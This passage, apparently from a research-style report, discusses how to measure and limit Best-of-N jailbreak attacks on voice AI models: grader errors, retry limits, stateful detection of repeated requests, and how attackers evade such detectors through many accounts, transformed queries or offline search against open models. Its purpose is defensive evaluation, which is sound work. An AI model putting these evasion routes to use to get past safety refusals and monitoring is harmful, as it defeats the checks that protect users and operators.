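Hughes and colleagues did this after filtering the answers automatically. They excluded very short answers, as well as answers that differed from the request by eight words or fewer, since these mostly repeated it. They also excluded answers with phrases suggesting that the model was trying to decode a hidden message rather than comply. The filters could discard a short but harmful answer, and nobody reviewed the answers that the grader passed as safe, so the method is more likely to understate than overstate the attack's success.

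*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how much this review can matter. It reports human ratings of 6,642 answers from four open text models, all of which one automatic grader had flagged as harmful. In one comparison of attacks, correcting for false flags moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Because the sample excludes unflagged answers, including the many plain refusals that are easy to grade, the paper's broader claim that graders do little better than a coin toss is less general than it sounds.

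The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If half of all flagged answers are actually harmful and the errors are independent, five flagged answers will include at least one harmful answer 97% of the time.

Requiring verdicts to agree removes only some grading errors. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a jailbreak only if the grader gives the same verdict several times, which filters out errors caused by the grader's randomness but not mistakes it makes every time. Different graders can also share a mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which nearly all the graders agreed with one another but not with people.

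A purifier can also change the grader's error rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which the same grader overstates attack success on one system and understates it on another. It also notes that confused answers often cause false flags. Heavily altered audio is likely to produce more confused answers, so people should check a sample of the grader's verdicts from each purifier condition.

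### What else to report

Testers should report the attack success rate for each number of attempts, not just the largest. They should also report the share of harmless requests that the model refuses with the purifier off, with its random choices fixed, and with fresh random choices on each attempt. To show whether speech stays intelligible, they can measure the word error rate on purified recordings and the quality of the answers to ordinary questions.

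Delay matters in a live conversation, and occasional long waits may not show in the average. Feng and colleagues separate the time spent preparing audio in advance from the time spent after a request arrives. An attacker can prepare recordings in advance, but a purifier always runs while the user waits.

### Fewer attempts instead of safer ones

A limit on retries reduces N, the number of attempts, but does not change p, the chance that each attempt succeeds. The table assumes the same values of p as the earlier examples of a random purifier, 20% for optimized audio and 0.5% for a plain request.

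| Attempts allowed | Optimized audio succeeds | Plain request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 49% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 99% | 9.5% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 92% |

A limit of 20 would remove most of the risk from the plain request but almost none from the optimized audio. Limits are therefore most useful against the rare failures that Best-of-N sampling exploits.

The simplest limit is a cap on requests per minute or hour. Operators often set such caps to manage load, but these are far too high to stop retries. In 2019, Google's image recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute, so 500 attempts would take 17 seconds. A cap of 20 requests an hour would make 500 attempts take 25 hours, but it would also cut off an ordinary conversation within minutes, so a useful limit has to count only similar requests.

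### Recognizing repeated requests

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a way to limit retries against image classifiers. Their system stores each user's recent queries as short lists of numbers, computed by a neural network that gives similar pictures similar numbers. It compares each new query with the 50 most similar stored ones. If the average distance to them is too small, the operator cancels the account.

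They measured security by the number of accounts an attacker would need. One standard attack took about 14,700 queries to produce an adversarial image and triggered 288 detections. They then tried to evade their own detector by randomly transforming each query, such as by rotating the image or changing its brightness, so that the queries would look unrelated. The most effective transformations, which a neural network had learned to produce, still triggered 97 detections per successful attack.

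These figures are less reassuring for Best-of-N because the detector can't react until it has 50 earlier queries to compare, which gives each account about 50 attempts before it can be flagged. That hardly helps an attacker who needs thousands of queries, but a Best-of-N attacker could make 500 attempts with ten accounts. A voice service would have to react after far fewer repeats. With fewer queries to compare, it would have to flag only closer matches to avoid raising more false alarms.

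The detector would probably also have to compare words rather than sounds. The encoders that Cheng and colleagues examined grouped recordings mainly by type of edit, so a detector built on an encoder's output could mistake two different requests with the same background noise for repeats and miss two differently edited versions of one request. Transcripts should work better, because speech recognition made few errors on the altered recordings that Feng and colleagues checked. Exact matching would be too strict, because when Zhang and colleagues standardized letter case, spacing and character forms in randomly altered text prompts, none of the variants became identical. If an attacker translated or reworded the request, the detector would have to compare meanings.

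Attackers have adapted to image detectors as well. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) describes several attacks designed to evade similarity checks, and adds a check for patterns over time in the classifier's results. For a voice model, a comparable sign might be a long run of refusals on related subjects.

### Ordinary users who repeat themselves

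Chen, Carlini and Wagner set their threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless images arriving in random order, but real users don't send queries in random order. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar and cause false alarms. This problem is likely to be worse for voice assistants, because people repeat themselves when an assistant mishears them. This perhaps happens most often to people in noisy places or people whose speech the model handles badly.

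An operator can avoid many of these false alarms by counting only repeats of requests that the model refused. But models also refuse harmless requests, and someone who tries again after a mistaken refusal looks much like an attacker. Instead of suspending the account, the operator can take the milder step of repeating the earlier refusal whenever a new request closely matches a refused one. This denies the attacker another random draw, but it also makes mistaken refusals harder to get past.

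### Accounts and open models

Suspending accounts makes retries harder only if opening a new account requires something like a verified phone number or a payment card. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest delaying the suspension by a random number of queries so that the attacker can't tell which query caused it. In a Best-of-N attack, however, each query made during the delay would give the attacker another chance to succeed.

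There is little public evidence of how voice services use such measures, apart from OpenAI's mention of degraded service for repeat abusers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because sending them harmful text to grade often led to account suspensions. This suggests that some companies act on repeated harmful requests, but the paper doesn't say which ones or after how many requests.

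Attackers can also spread attempts over many accounts. With a limit of three similar attempts per account, 100 accounts allow 300 attempts, which would give the plain request in the table a 78% chance of success. *Blacklight* (2020) criticized the 2019 detector for being vulnerable to persistent attackers with several accounts.

*TwinGate* (2026) compares each request with the history of all users to catch attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that none of ten defences, including an adapted version of TwinGate, stopped such attackers without blocking too many harmless requests. Repeated copies of one harmful request should be easier to link than pieces of a task, but neither paper tested repeated copies.

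A limit on retries doesn't restrict someone who runs an open model on their own computer. If a service uses the same model, an attacker can search for a working recording offline and submit only that one. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that their detector can't detect such offline attacks and that it depends on keeping the model secret. A purifier that the attacker can't copy might still stop the recording from working, since many Best-of-N successes are fragile. A limit on retries would then restrict how often the attacker could resend it.
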